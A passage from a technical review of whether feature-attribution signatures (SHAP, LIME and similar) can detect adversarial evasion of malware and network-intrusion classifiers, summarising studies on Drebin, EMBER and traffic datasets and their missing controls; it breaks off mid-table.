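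They did not measure the overlap between two different clean flows, or between repeated explanations of the same flow. A SHAP overlap of 0.32 would be a strong sign of an attack if ordinary flows of the same kind usually overlapped by 0.9, but useless if they usually overlapped by 0.3.

### Substitutes for the original

A detector could replace the missing original with the average signature of clean flows in the class the base classifier predicted. Clean flows would then no longer have near-zero drift, because each differs from the average. Suppose half of benign flows are web requests with an attribution of −0.6 for the destination port, and the other half are name lookups with an attribution of 0. The average is −0.3, so every benign flow has a drift of 0.3 on that feature. An evasive flow with an attribution of −0.3 would show no drift there, although no benign flow has that value. An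 autoencoder like the one Sharma and colleagues trained can handle this better, because it can learn several typical patterns instead of one average.

Wali, Farrukh and Khan (2025) come closest to testing an average as the reference, in *Explainable AI and random forest based reliable intrusion detection system*. They extract a global SHAP explanation of a random forest during training and use it to judge how credible each new prediction is. Secondary classifiers then re-examine the predictions with low credibility. The system was 98.5% accurate against HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels, and 100% accurate on the CICIDS traffic dataset. These figures include the secondary classifiers, so they do not show how well the comparison with the global explanation alone detects manipulation.

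A nearest clean neighbour would be a more specific reference than an average. The detector would search a store of known flows for the one most like the new input and compute the drift between the two. If the store includes known attacks and the nearest flow is one of them, its label is already a warning, and the attributions may add little. If the store contains only benign flows, an evasive flow and a benign outlier may both be quite different from their nearest neighbours, and both would then show high drift.

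Even a close neighbour may not help if the base classifier is a set of boosted trees. Rajhans and Khawarey extended their study to such models in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026). One of their attacks, ZOO, estimates gradients by changing each feature slightly and measuring how the score changes. On a tree model, most of these estimates were zero, so the attack was nearly random noise. On a dataset of encrypted traffic, the model's accuracy averaged 99.7% under this attack, against 99.9% on clean flows.

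The attributions moved anyway. Rajhans and Khawarey summarise drift over ten perturbation sizes, from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, in an index:

ESI = 1 − (average drift over all sizes) / (drift at the largest size)

If drift grew in proportion to the perturbation, the index would be 0.5. For the encrypted traffic it was 0.056, the value the formula gives when drift is already at its maximum at the smallest perturbation tested, 0.033 standard deviations. The index divides drift by the model's own maximum, so it does not show how large the drift was. It does suggest that a tiny, harmless difference between two flows can move the attributions about as far as a difference nine times larger. Natural differences between a flow and its nearest neighbour could have the same effect.

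The detector could also make its own comparison copy from the input it receives, as Jha and colleagues do by masking pixels. For traffic, it could make small, valid changes to copies of a flow and measure the drift between the original and the copies. This approach is consistent with the boundary argument but has the same weakness, because clean flows that the base classifier is unsure about would probably also show high drift.

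Yang and colleagues also began by comparing adversarial images with their originals, then found a statistic that needs only the adversarial image. None of the drift studies above developed such a statistic for network traffic, or tested a nearest neighbour or a self-made copy in place of the original. Such a test would have to use unmodified flows as the negative class and choose their references in the same way as for the evasive flows. With overlapping windows like those from TON_IoT, it would also have to exclude neighbouring windows from the store, or the detector could find a near-copy of the original there.

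## What has been shown on Drebin and EMBER features?

Nobody appears to have published a second-stage detector trained on attributions of Drebin or EMBER features, so there are no detection or false alarm rates for either feature set. The evidence on malware is indirect and comes from studies that used attributions to estimate a classifier's robustness, to find features an attacker had added, or to compare files before and after modification.

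Existing malware defences use information other than feature attributions. *Combination of General-Purpose and Attack-Specific Detectors against Adversarial Malware*, by Namura, Kimura and Cheng, proposes a two-stage system. A general detector examines every file, and then detectors that were each trained on data from one kind of attack re-examine the files it labelled benign. An attribution-based system uses the same order, but the paper's outline of its method has no explanation step. On Android, *DeepTrust* (2025) won a competition for robust malware detection with a false positive rate below 1%. It combines models that represent the same app in very different ways, which makes the combined decision hard for an attacker to predict. An attribution-based detector would have to compete with systems like these.

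### Evenness and robustness on Android

Melis and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed comparison of Drebin attributions with resistance to attack. They expected that a classifier relying on many features would be harder to fool than one relying on a handful, if the attacker could add only a few features to an app. They therefore measured how evenly an app's total attribution is divided among its features.

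Let r be an app's attributions, sorted by absolute size, and let F(r, k) be the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to the k largest. With m features, the evenness is

E₁ = 2/(m − 1) × [m − Σₖ F(r, k)]

This measure is 1 if all the attributions are the same size and 0 if one feature has all of the attribution. A simpler measure, E₂, divides the average absolute attribution by the largest one. The paper sets m, the number of attributions averaged, to 1,000, but its values for two example apps imply that m is 43 for one and about 204 for the other. These are probably the numbers of features the two apps contain.

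Melis and colleagues trained five classifiers on the Drebin apps and on Tesseract, a collection of about 130,000 apps from 2014 to 2016. They included Sec-SVM, the weight-limited version of Drebin's linear model, and SVM-RBF, a nonlinear support vector machine. A simulated attacker with full knowledge of each classifier added increasing numbers of features to malicious apps. The study measured each app's robustness as the average of e^(−loss) over different numbers of added features. The loss is large when the classifier's score is badly wrong.

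The correlations between evenness (E₁ from integrated gradients) and robustness across apps were as follows.

| Classifier | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| SVM-RBF | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |

All ten correlations are positive, but their strength varies a lot. Evenness accounts for about 77% of the variation in robustness for SVM-RBF on Tesseract, and only 3% for ridge regression. The text reports p-values below 0.01 for every classifier on Tesseract, but the table lists some of the ridge regression values only as below 0.1.

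The correlation between evenness and robustness also depends on the attribution method. A linear model has the same plain gradient for every app, so evenness computed from it is constant and cannot correlate with robustness. For SVM-RBF on Tesseract, plain gradients gave a correlation of −0.78, so apps with more even explanations tended to be less robust.

### Why evenness is not a test for one app

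Evenness helps to predict how many features an attacker would have to add to an app, but not whether someone has already added any. An app with uneven attributions may be easy to disguise even though nobody has modified it. Melis and colleagues recommend evenness for choosing between classifiers, but did not test whether it separates modified apps from unmodified ones.

It would probably do this badly, because an attack can raise or lower evenness. Suppose a malicious app has four features with attributions of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the attacker wants to cancel the total of 8.

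| App | Attributions | E₁ | E₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| One strong feature added | 4, 2, 1, 1, −8 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Four weaker features added | 4, 2, 1, 1, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Both attacks lower the score by the same amount, but one lowers E₁ and the other raises it. Both measures also ignore the signs of the attributions, so an unmodified app with eight positive attributions of the same sizes would have the same evenness as the app in the last row. Evenness therefore doesn't capture the conflict between malicious and benign evidence that makes an evasive app look unusual in a linear model.

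Evenness can be misleading as a measure of a single app's robustness. Melis and colleagues give two examples for Sec-SVM. The attacker had to add at least 31 features to disguise a fake installer with an E₁ of 73%, but 39 to disguise an app from the Plankton malware family with a lower E₁ of 63%.

Melis and colleagues limit their conclusions to attacks that change a few yes-or-no features. They leave dense numerical features to future work, so the correlations may not hold for EMBER, where one edit to a file can change hundreds of values.

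### Recovering the features an attacker added

In *How Does It Detect A Malicious App?*, Lu and Thing (2021) tested whether an explanation of an evasive app points to the attacker's additions. They used their own attribution method, the MPT explainer, named after modern portfolio theory, which spreads an investment over several assets to limit risk.

The experiments used 11,110 Drebin apps, half of them malicious, and two base classifiers: an SVM-RBF and BERT, a neural network designed for text. Each detected about 96% of the malware with about 4% false positives. Because BERT's input is hard to perturb directly, the explanations for BERT came from a second SVM trained to imitate it.

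A search algorithm then added permissions to the feature vectors of 200 malicious apps, without changing the apps themselves, until both classifiers labelled them benign. It produced 29,821 evasive versions, from which Lu and Thing drew about 500 for each classifier, spread evenly over five ranges of the benign score. Lu and Thing divide each feature's value by the number of features in the app, so each added permission both adds benign evidence and weakens the malicious features already there.

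Lu and Thing count an explanation as good if more than a chosen share of the added permissions have positive attributions, which means they supported the benign verdict. The table shows the percentage of apps with a good explanation. The added permissions came from benign apps in one version of the attack and from malware in the other.

| Added permissions recovered | SVM, from benign apps | BERT, from benign apps | SVM, from malware | BERT, from malware |
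|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 91% | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| More than 40% | 58% | 59% | 94% | 95% |
| More than 50% | 31% | 34% | 68% | 64% |
| More than 60% | 22% | 23% | 29% | 35% |
| More than 90% | 18% | 18% | 13% | 19% |

The results look good only at low thresholds. When the additions were permissions from benign apps, the explainer recovered more than half of them in about a third of the apps. Choosing the sign of each attribution by coin toss would have done so in nearly half of the apps.

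Recovery was better when the classifier was confident in its wrong verdict. For the SVM, every app with a benign score above 0.9 passed the 40% threshold, compared with only 45% of apps that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 and had at most 30 additions. This fits the cancellation argument, in which a confident evasion needs more benign evidence, although the pattern was less regular for BERT.

The method is also doubtful because the MPT explainer's published formula tends to give more influential features smaller attributions, the opposite of what Lu and Thing intend. The explainer scales each feature's value down in 50 steps and records how the score changes. It then chooses the attributions a that add up to 1 and minimise aᵀQa, where Q contains the variances and covariances of those changes. If two features change the score independently, with variances of 4 and 1, the more influential one gets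 0.2 and the other 0.8. Both values are also positive, so both features would count as recovered whatever their effect on the verdict.

### PhilaeX and the missing comparison

Lu and Thing's *PhilaeX* (2022) repeated the test with a different method. It first looks for a core set of features that brings the classifier's score close to 0.5, the midpoint between the two classes. It then adds features that push the score towards the classifier's actual prediction, and fits a linear model to the selected features to get their attributions.

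For the SVM, nearly 100% of PhilaeX's explanations were good at every threshold below 40%, a higher share than the MPT explainer, LIME or SHAP achieved. The advantage was smaller for BERT. PhilaeX was also faster, taking about 6.4 seconds per app compared with 15.4 for the MPT explainer.

SHAP did worst at the higher thresholds because it gave most features an attribution of zero. KernelSHAP can be set to keep only a few features in each explanation, which may explain the zeros. Even when SHAP drops most of the added permissions from a signature, a second-stage detector could still use the signature if the remaining values form a recognisable pattern.

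Neither study measured how many of the app's original features also got positive attributions. An explainer that made every attribution positive would score 100% at every threshold but reveal nothing about the attack. This is a real concern because Lu and Thing found that the MPT explainer gave positive values to some original features.

The test also included no unmodified benign apps. In those apps, ordinary permissions that the developer included support the benign verdict. Lu and Thing knew in advance which permissions the attack had added, but a second-stage detector has to decide from one explanation whether an attack added any.

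For features taken from code, inspecting the app may work better than explaining the score. Melis and colleagues point out that a defender could discard all features from code that never runs. The attacker would then have to change working code and risk breaking the app. Discarding these features would not help against added permissions.

### Attackers who choose features efficiently

Amich and Eshete asked a similar question about Windows malware. In the experiment described earlier, their attacker knew nothing about the model and made many useless changes.

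In a second experiment, the attacker first explained each malicious sample, then changed only features that supported the malicious verdict. The table compares the two attacks.

| Features and model | Accuracy under attack, original | Accuracy under attack, guided | Most changes pushed towards benign, original | Most changes pushed towards benign, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, boosted trees | 56% | 27% | 95% | 99.6% |
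| EMBER, neural network | 12% | 12% | 97% | 98% |
| Sandbox, neural network | 6% | 0% | 35% | 92% |
| Sandbox, logistic regression | 22% | 0% | 35% | 96% |
| Sandbox, decision tree | 8% | 1% | 67% | 99% |
| Sandbox, random forest | 19% | 0% | 36% | 49% |
| Sandbox, extra trees | 16% | 0% | 33% | 48% |

For most models, the more efficient attack left a clearer trace in the explanation. This is encouraging for a second-stage detector, because a capable attacker has good reason to avoid useless changes. The exceptions are the random forest and extra trees, which both average many decision trees. In about half of their samples, most of the changes still did not appear as evidence for the benign verdict.

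LIME may cause some of this because it fits a linear model to a function that changes in steps. It made mistakes even on logistic regression, where a feature pushes the score in the same direction in every file. After the guided attack, LIME attributed 6% of the changes to the wrong side.

The high rates on EMBER cover only the features that the attack changed. Amich and Eshete do not compare these rates with those for the unchanged features, many of which may also push towards benign when the model labels a sample benign. The changed features are useful to a detector only if they stand out from the rest.

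### Modified Windows programs

The studies above changed feature vectors. *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2024) instead modified real Windows malware with five attacks that keep the programs working. Imran's doctoral thesis, *AI-based Methods for Generating Adversarial and Synthetic Data in Cybersecurity* (2025), includes the same experiments.

The base classifiers were MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and a set of gradient-boosted decision trees that uses EMBER features. On about 27,000 unmodified files, the tree model detected 87% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the benign files. MalConv detected 62% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the benign files.

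Four of the attacks change or add bytes that the program does not use when it runs. The fifth, GAMMA, adds content from legitimate programs. The researchers tested the tree model only on modified files that had fooled MalConv. They used SHAP to rank the tree model's 20 most important features before and after each attack.

| Attack | Modified files that fooled MalConv | Change in files missed by the tree model | Ranking of the top 20 features |
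|---|---|---|---|
| Extend | 7,951 | +306 | changed |
| GAMMA | 6,857 | +1,266 | changed |
| Full DOS | 6,115 | −10 | same |
| FGSM padding + slack | 4,384 | −157 | changed |
| Shift | 3,423 | +41 | changed |

The third column appears to be a net figure, so a negative number means the tree model detected more files after the attack than before. Only GAMMA had a large effect on the tree model, though its net gain was less than a fifth of the files.

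The SHAP results therefore describe mostly files that did not newly evade the tree model. The ranking changed even for the attack that made the tree model detect 157 more files. A change in attributions shows that something in the file is different, but the attack may have failed or even made detection more likely. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites work in which SHAP and integrated-gradients attributions for neural networks also changed although the label stayed the same.

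A ranking over thousands of files also summarizes the whole group. Two features can swap places because of small changes in many files or large changes in a few, and the ranking can stay the same even when every attribution shrinks by the same proportion. A second-stage detector needs a measure of how much a single file's attributions differ from those of ordinary files, including benign ones. On Android, Wang (2022) plots SHAP values for individual apps before and after modification, but only for two.

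### Which feature groups can shift

The edits limit which EMBER features can change. *Adversarial Training to Improve Accuracy and Robustness* (Lobascio, Andresini and colleagues, 2025) lists the size of each feature group in the 2,381-feature version. The last column of the table below follows from what each group records.

| Feature group | Number of features | Effect of adding content in a new section |
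|---|---|---|
| Byte histogram | 256 | changes |
| Byte-entropy histogram | 256 | changes |
| Strings | 104 | changes if the content contains text |
| General file information | 10 | file size changes |
| Header | 62 | few changes |
| Sections | 255 | changes |
| Imports | 1,280 | none |
| Exports | 128 | none |
| Data directories | 30 | few changes |

An attack such as GAMMA can therefore change the histograms, strings, file size and section features, while the imports and exports, which make up 59% of the vector, stay the same. Full DOS overwrites only a few bytes in an old part of the header that EMBER does not record field by field. It changes little except the histograms and perhaps the strings, and those only slightly, which fits the unchanged SHAP ranking.

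In a tree model, the attributions for imports can shift even when the imports do not change, whereas in a linear model, features with unchanged values would keep their attributions.

### How decision trees change the signature

Gradient methods do not work on EMBER's decision trees, but TreeSHAP does. Its running time depends on the number and size of the trees, not on the number of possible feature subsets, so it is practical for EMBER's 2,381 features.

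But the SHAP values jump whenever a feature crosses a threshold in one of the trees. Suppose a tree has a single split on file size and adds 0.3 to the score for files up to 1 megabyte and −0.5 for larger ones. When a file grows from 0.99 to 1.01 megabytes, its attribution for size falls by 0.8. If it then grows to 50 megabytes, the attribution doesn't change. A full model has many trees with different thresholds, which smooths the jumps but does not remove them.

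The size of the change in a signature therefore does not reliably indicate the size of the edit. The signatures of two legitimate files on either side of a threshold can also differ as much as those of a malicious file before and after an attack. Rajhans and Khawarey's results for boosted trees on network traffic suggest the same problem.

Trees also combine features, which can remove the conflict that a detector looks for. For example, a tree might add 1.2 to the score only if a file imports a suspicious function and is smaller than 1 megabyte. The background is a single large file without that import.

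| File | Attribution for the import | Attribution for file size | Contribution of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Same malware after it grows past 1 megabyte | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The import's attribution disappeared even though the attacker never changed the import. In the linear example, the malicious evidence stayed in the signature and the attacker had to outweigh it. With this tree, the attacker removed that evidence from the signature, leaving no opposing contributions. A real model has trees of both kinds, so an evasive file may show some conflict, but a linear example cannot be used to predict how much.

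### Hashed and correlated features

More than half of an EMBER vector comes from hashing. The extractor hashes imports, exported functions and section properties, according to *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024). A SHAP value for a hashed feature therefore applies to a numbered slot rather than a named item. If the programs in a dataset import 50,000 different functions, each of the 1,024 function slots stands for about 49 of them. A rare import in a legitimate program can share a slot with a function that is common in malware, and it then gets the same attribution.

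EMBER's hashing of imports makes it harder to check whether a combination of features is plausible. An analyst can ask why an Android app requests permission to send messages if its code never sends any, but can't question a high attribution for slot 317 in the same way without knowing which import produced it.

Correlation between features also makes the signature less stable. File size appears directly in the general information and indirectly in the section sizes and some data directories. If several of these features are almost equally useful for a split, small differences in the training data can decide which one the algorithm chooses. Retraining the model may therefore move much of the attribution from file size to section size, even if the scores hardly change. A second-stage detector trained on the old signatures could then treat ordinary files as unusual.

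Real edits also spread their effect over many correlated features. If added content lowers the score by 3 in log-odds and TreeSHAP divides this drop equally among 600 features, each attribution falls by only 0.005. A detector that checks each feature against its normal range would miss such a small change.

SHAP values are additive, so a detector could instead sum them within each of the nine feature groups. The same edit would then appear as a drop of 3 across a few groups. Group totals also reduce the effect of correlated features that swap attributions within a group. However, positive and negative attributions in the same group would cancel, and the detector would lose any information in their opposing signs.

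Using a late layer of a neural network can also shorten the signature. The network that Lobascio and colleagues trained on EMBER features has a late layer of only eight neurons. For that layer, a signature like the one Fidel and colleagues used for images would have 16 numbers, one for each pair of neuron and class. About half of those numbers would add little, because with two classes, evidence for one is usually evidence against the other.

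### Files for a direct test

Researchers could already run the missing experiment on Windows files. The collection used in the 2024 paper contains 28,730 modified malicious files and 13,494 benign ones, and Lobascio and colleagues have reused it to test their own model. Researchers could use TreeSHAP to compute a signature for every file, then train a second-stage detector on part of the collection and test it on the rest.

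The test set should include only modified files that fool the tree model, since those are the ones a second stage has to catch. Most of them would come from GAMMA. All versions of the same malware would also have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the detector could recognise a program it had already seen in another form.

According to Lobascio and colleagues, the benign files date from 2017 and 2018, but the malware dates from 2021 to 2023. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by signs of age, such as timestamps and compiler versions, without learning anything about manipulation. This may have affected *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, where the tree model's accuracy on unmodified files rose from 93% to 99.5% after retraining on the same collection, though more recent training data could also explain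 part of the rise. A fair test of the second stage would need benign files from the same years as the malware, and many more of them, because a false alarm rate of 0.1% on the present set is only 13 files.

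## Do attributions add enough over the raw input to justify their cost?

A direct test on EMBER files would need to compare a second-stage detector trained on SHAP attributions with one trained on the features alone, which most of the studies so far have not done. The first detector might catch evasive files because their attributions are unusual, or simply because their features are. If the features are enough, the second detector would work as well without SHAP.

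### No new information

After training, the base classifier f and the background set B stay the same, so an exact attribution method A always turns the same input into the same signature:

φ = A(x; f, B)

Let Y record whether someone manipulated the input. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(Y; φ) ≤ I(Y; x)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The best possible detector that reads signatures therefore can't beat the best possible detector that reads features. Random sampling, as in LIME and KernelSHAP, doesn't change this, because the random numbers have nothing to do with the manipulation.

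A signature can also lose information. If the base classifier ignores a feature, that feature's attribution is zero whatever its value, so an impossible value would not show up in the signature.

For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the feature shifted by a constant and multiplied by its weight. A decision tree can therefore make the same splits on attributions as on raw features, and a logistic regression can undo the multiplication by adjusting its own weights. If the detector first standardises its inputs to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as is common, the attributions become identical to the raw features, except that features with negative weights change sign.

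Even the total of the absolute attributions, which rose from 3.2 to 5.6 in the earlier Drebin example, has a raw-feature equivalent. With yes-or-no features and an all-zero background, it is

Σ |wᵢ| xᵢ

This is a weighted sum of the raw features, so a linear detector could compute it without any attributions.

### Why attributions might still help

A detector would have to learn roughly 545,000 weights to compute that sum from raw features, and most of those features would never appear in a training set of a thousand evasive apps. The base classifier has already learned its weights from about 129,000 apps. Because the attributions are computed from those weights, the detector needs to learn only one threshold. Attributions could therefore help a lot when the detector has little training data.

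Attributions can also help a detector trained only on clean data, even when the base classifier is linear. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs two raw features with an error of 0.1 each, and the base classifier gives them weights of 5 and 0.1. Both errors count equally on the raw features. On the attributions, the same errors scaled by the weights would be 0.5 and 0.01, which add 0.25 and 0.0001 to the squared error. The detector then responds mainly to changes that affect the classifier's verdict.

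When the base classifier is nonlinear, attributions should also make it easier for a detector to learn where that classifier goes wrong. The same file can evade one classifier and not another, so a detector that reads only features has to learn its base classifier's errors indirectly. Attributions depend on the base classifier and so carry more direct information about it. But the classifier's output scores and the values of its hidden neurons (activations) do too, and the classifier computes those anyway.

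### The missing control

Researchers could measure the benefit of attributions by training separate detectors of the same type on raw features, hidden activations, output scores and attributions, using the same training examples, attacks and false alarm rate. If the detector trained on attributions only matched the one trained on scores, it would mostly be learning that evasive inputs have unusual scores. If it only matched the one trained on activations, the benefit would come from access to the classifier's internals rather than from the attributions.

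The activation control matters most for the detector of Fidel and colleagues, which reads 640 SHAP values for 64 neurons. If they explained the class scores before the network turned them into probabilities, those scores are weighted sums of the 64 activations, and the SHAP value of neuron j for class k is

φₖⱼ = Wₖⱼ(aⱼ − average of aⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the neuron's activation and Wₖⱼ is its weight for that class. The 640 numbers would then be the 64 activations, shifted and multiplied by each of ten fixed weights. The detector's first layer could do this itself. If the attributions explain probabilities instead, the relationship is more complicated, but the signature still depends only on the 64 activations and the background.

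Fidel and colleagues did not train their detector on the activations, but they list published results for earlier detectors, including one that uses activations and averaged 87% accuracy when trained and tested on the same attacks. That detector was evaluated on different attacks from theirs, so the difference between the two detectors' results doesn't measure what SHAP added.

None of the main studies ran the full control, although some made part of the comparison.

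| Detector | Comparison | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| X-Ensemble | a network that reads only the image | whether the gain comes from attributions or from a larger ensemble |
| ML-LOO | three detectors that read neuron outputs | how its own logistic regression would do on those outputs |
| Fidel and colleagues | published results of other detectors | all three controls |
| Ko and Lim | a detector that filters noise out of images | how their autoencoders would do on the images |
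| Güvenç Paltun and colleagues | LIME, permutation importance and no second stage | how the same rule would do on the five raw features |
| Sharma and colleagues | a model with a contradictory description | whether SHAP or the autoencoder produced the result |

X-Ensemble offers the best evidence that attributions help, at least for images. It did better than the image-only network mainly on attacks whose changes are hard to see.

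### A raw-feature detector on Drebin

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan et al., 2017) tested two detectors on Drebin without using attributions. It reduced the feature set to 955 features and used a neural network as the base classifier.

Their first method compares a batch of suspicious inputs with a batch of ordinary ones. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

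average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

In this formula, x and x′ come from one batch, y and y′ from the other, and k is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The result is large when inputs resemble others in their own batch more than those in the other batch. The test then estimates how often a difference that large would occur by chance.

With batches of 50, the test detected the JSMA attack on Drebin in all 200 repetitions, although the attack changed only about two features per app. It wrongly flagged about 5% of unmodified batches. But it can't identify the manipulated inputs, and it becomes less reliable when most of the batch is legitimate. If 100 of every 100,000 files are evasive, only about 1 in 20 random batches of 50 contains an evasive file. Grosse and colleagues tried the test on single inputs, but it did not work well enough.

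For single inputs, they retrained the base classifier with an extra "outlier" class for adversarial examples. They then attacked the original network with JSMA and tested the retrained one on the resulting vectors. It put 98.6% of them in the outlier class and misclassified 0.8%. Its accuracy on unmodified apps fell by about 0.2 percentage points, to 97.5%, so it wrongly flagged at most about 2.5% of them as outliers.

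An attribution-based detector for Drebin would have to beat this figure. However, Grosse and colleagues let the attack change any feature without checking that the apps would still work, which may have made detection easier. Most of the attribution studies also assume an attacker who targets the base classifier and ignores the detector.

The method was much weaker when the attack took the outlier class into account. Against examples made with a substitute model that also had an outlier class, the retrained network flagged 47.1% and misclassified 35.8%. A direct attack on the retrained network still succeeded, but it had to change an average of 5.8 features instead of 2.3.

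### Raw features and scores in network traffic

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MANDA*, built a detector for intrusion detection systems from two scores. The first compares the base classifier's verdict with that of a second model, which assigns each flow the label of similar known flows. If p and q are the two models' class probabilities, the score is

‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖

The score is 0 when both models are certain and agree, and about 0.59 when they are certain and disagree. An evasive flow, which the base classifier labels benign, should therefore get a high score if it still resembles known attacks.

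The second score measures how much the base classifier's output varies when small random noise is added to the flow many times. It tests the boundary argument without computing attributions. A logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial flows combines the two scores.

The main test used NSL-KDD, with attacks that changed only some of the features, each by at most 5%. The comparison detector, Artifact, uses the same method as the activation-based KD+BU detector. These are the detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate:

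| Detector | FGSM | Basic Iterative Method | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar flows only | 94.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Noise only | 17.3% | 27.9% | 71.0% |
| MANDA, both scores | 92.9% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Artifact | 12.6% | 14.8% | 28.1% |

The similar-flows score did best on its own. The 98.41% reported for MANDA in the paper's summary is this score's result against the Basic Iterative Method. Combining the scores worked better on a second dataset, CICIDS2017. MANDA detected 95% of the adversarial flows there at a false alarm rate of 2.5–7.0%, compared with 3.8–9.4% for the similar-flows score alone. Even a 2.5% rate would mean many false alarms on a busy network.

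The weak result for noise suggests that many evasive flows are not much more sensitive than clean ones, so an attribution-based detector for traffic would need to measure more than general sensitivity. The strong result for similar flows raises more doubt about whether SHAP is needed, because it comes from comparing the raw features with the verdict. No study has tested MANDA and an attribution-based detector on the same flows.

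### When SHAP only explains the detector

A detector can use SHAP without relying on an attribution signature. In *An interpretable approach for trustworthy intrusion detection systems against evasion samples*, Nguyen, Do Hoang and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network on raw features from NSL-KDD. They used SHAP to choose the features before training and to explain the detector's decisions afterwards. They also left out the binary features that encode a flow's protocol, service and connection status, because FGSM could set them to meaningless values such as 0.2.

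Nguyen and colleagues' detector was 99.46% accurate on its first test set, comparable to Sharma and colleagues' SHAP autoencoder, but the test was probably too easy. They had too few evasive flows, so they generated more with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples between similar real ones. They did this before splitting the data into training and test sets, so many test flows probably closely resembled training flows.

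The detector's accuracy fell to 65.68% and its recall to 2.37% on flows from NSL-KDD's separate test collection, which includes attack types missing from the training collection. The published rates imply that it flagged 32 of 1,348 evasive flows and 140 of 2,895 normal ones. It was about twice as likely to flag a normal flow as an evasive one, and labelling every flow normal would have been more accurate.

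Nguyen and colleagues suggest several causes, including the base classifier's weak performance on the test collection and the small sample they used to choose features. Whatever the cause, a raw-feature detector can fail badly on unfamiliar traffic. Attributions might make a detector more reliable on such traffic, but the attribution studies on network traffic did not include an equivalent test.

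### Computing cost

For M features, LOO needs M + 1 model calls, including one for the original input. By default, KernelSHAP uses 2M + 2,048 maskings and calls the model on each masking once for every input in the background set. The table assumes a background set of 100 inputs.

| Input | Features | LOO model calls | Inputs scored for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT2023 flow | 39 | 40 | 212,600 |
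| EMBER vector | 2,381 | 2,382 | 681,000 |

Some shortcuts reduce the number of model calls. LOO can skip features that are already zero, so a Drebin app with 200 features needs 201 calls. For a linear model, LOO needs only one multiplication per feature. Masking EMBER's nine feature groups one at a time would take ten calls, but the signature would then have only nine numbers.

TreeSHAP and gradient methods avoid most of the repeated calls. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured the average time per explanation on four traffic datasets. The last column shows how many processes a network with 10,000 flows per second would need at that speed if each process explained one flow at a time.

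| Method | Base classifier | Time per flow | Processes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | neural network | 0.01 ms | 1 |
| SHAP | boosted trees | 0.10 ms | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | neural network | 0.70 ms | 7 |
| SHAP | random forest | 13.9 ms | 139 |
| SHAP | neural network | 65.1 ms | 651 |
| LIME | neural network | 92.2 ms | 922 |

They do not report the hardware or which SHAP algorithm they used for each classifier, although they probably used TreeSHAP for boosted trees, which took 0.10 ms. MANDA took about 0.26 ms per input on a desktop computer with a graphics card, much faster than SHAP on a neural network but slower than DeepLIFT or SHAP on boosted trees. Computation time alone therefore doesn't rule out attributions. Differences in hardware make closer comparisons unreliable.

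In their review, *XAI Optimization for Low-Latency Neural-Based Intrusion Detection Systems in Network Environments*, Hleha and Hol (2025) similarly conclude that SHAP and LIME are too slow for real-time detection, and they prefer gradient methods. They also suggest explaining only selected decisions, which works when the aim is to help an analyst understand alerts. But a second-stage detector has to examine the flows that the base classifier labels benign, which are most of the traffic. File scanning is less demanding because a 65 ms delay before a program opens would hardly matter.

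### Noise and the choice of reference

Unlike raw features, sampled attributions vary between runs on the same input. Suppose that, without this sampling noise, an attribution is normally distributed with a mean of 0 for clean flows and 0.3 for evasive ones, and a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A detector using only this attribution would have an AUC of 0.98. Sampling noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would reduce the AUC to 0.83. Averaging 16 runs per flow would raise it to 0.97 but require 16 times as much computation for the attributions.

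LIME can be noisy enough to matter. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that standard LIME was not perfectly repeatable in six tests, and in those tests the overlap between repeated runs averaged only 0.31. SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had perfect overlap in every case.

Even repeatable attributions depend on the reference input or background set. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed only DeepLIFT's reference, from a vector of zeros to a training flow near the decision boundary. At an FGSM strength of 0.1, with invalid values corrected, the cosine similarity between the attributions before and after the attack was −0.07 with the zero reference and 0.52 with the training flow. The study does not show which reference would make detection easier, because that also depends on how much clean flows differ from each other.

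Attribution methods also often disagree with each other. For one neural network on NSL-KDD, LIME and SHAP feature rankings had a correlation of −0.14. Kalakoti and colleagues rated DeepLIFT the most faithful and robust of four methods on real intrusion alerts, so it is a reasonable first choice for neural networks. But they tested how well the methods explained alerts and didn't test how well a second model could detect manipulation from the attributions.

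### Attributions based on impossible traffic

When SHAP fills in absent features from the background set, it may create an impossible flow, such as a UDP flow with a SYN flag, which only TCP connections have. The base classifier was not trained on such flows, so its scores for them are largely arbitrary, but those scores still affect the attributions.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if an attribution method queries only valid inputs, two classifiers that give the same answers to those queries get the same attributions. This guarantee no longer holds if the method also queries invalid inputs.

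Suppose two classifiers both score a TCP flow with a SYN flag at 0.6, a TCP flow without the flag at 0.4, and a UDP flow without the flag at 0.2. The background is the single TCP flow with the flag, and the input is the UDP flow without it. The classifiers give different scores to a UDP flow with a SYN flag, which is impossible.

| Classifier | Score for the impossible flow | SHAP value for protocol | SHAP value for SYN flag |
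|---|---|---|---|
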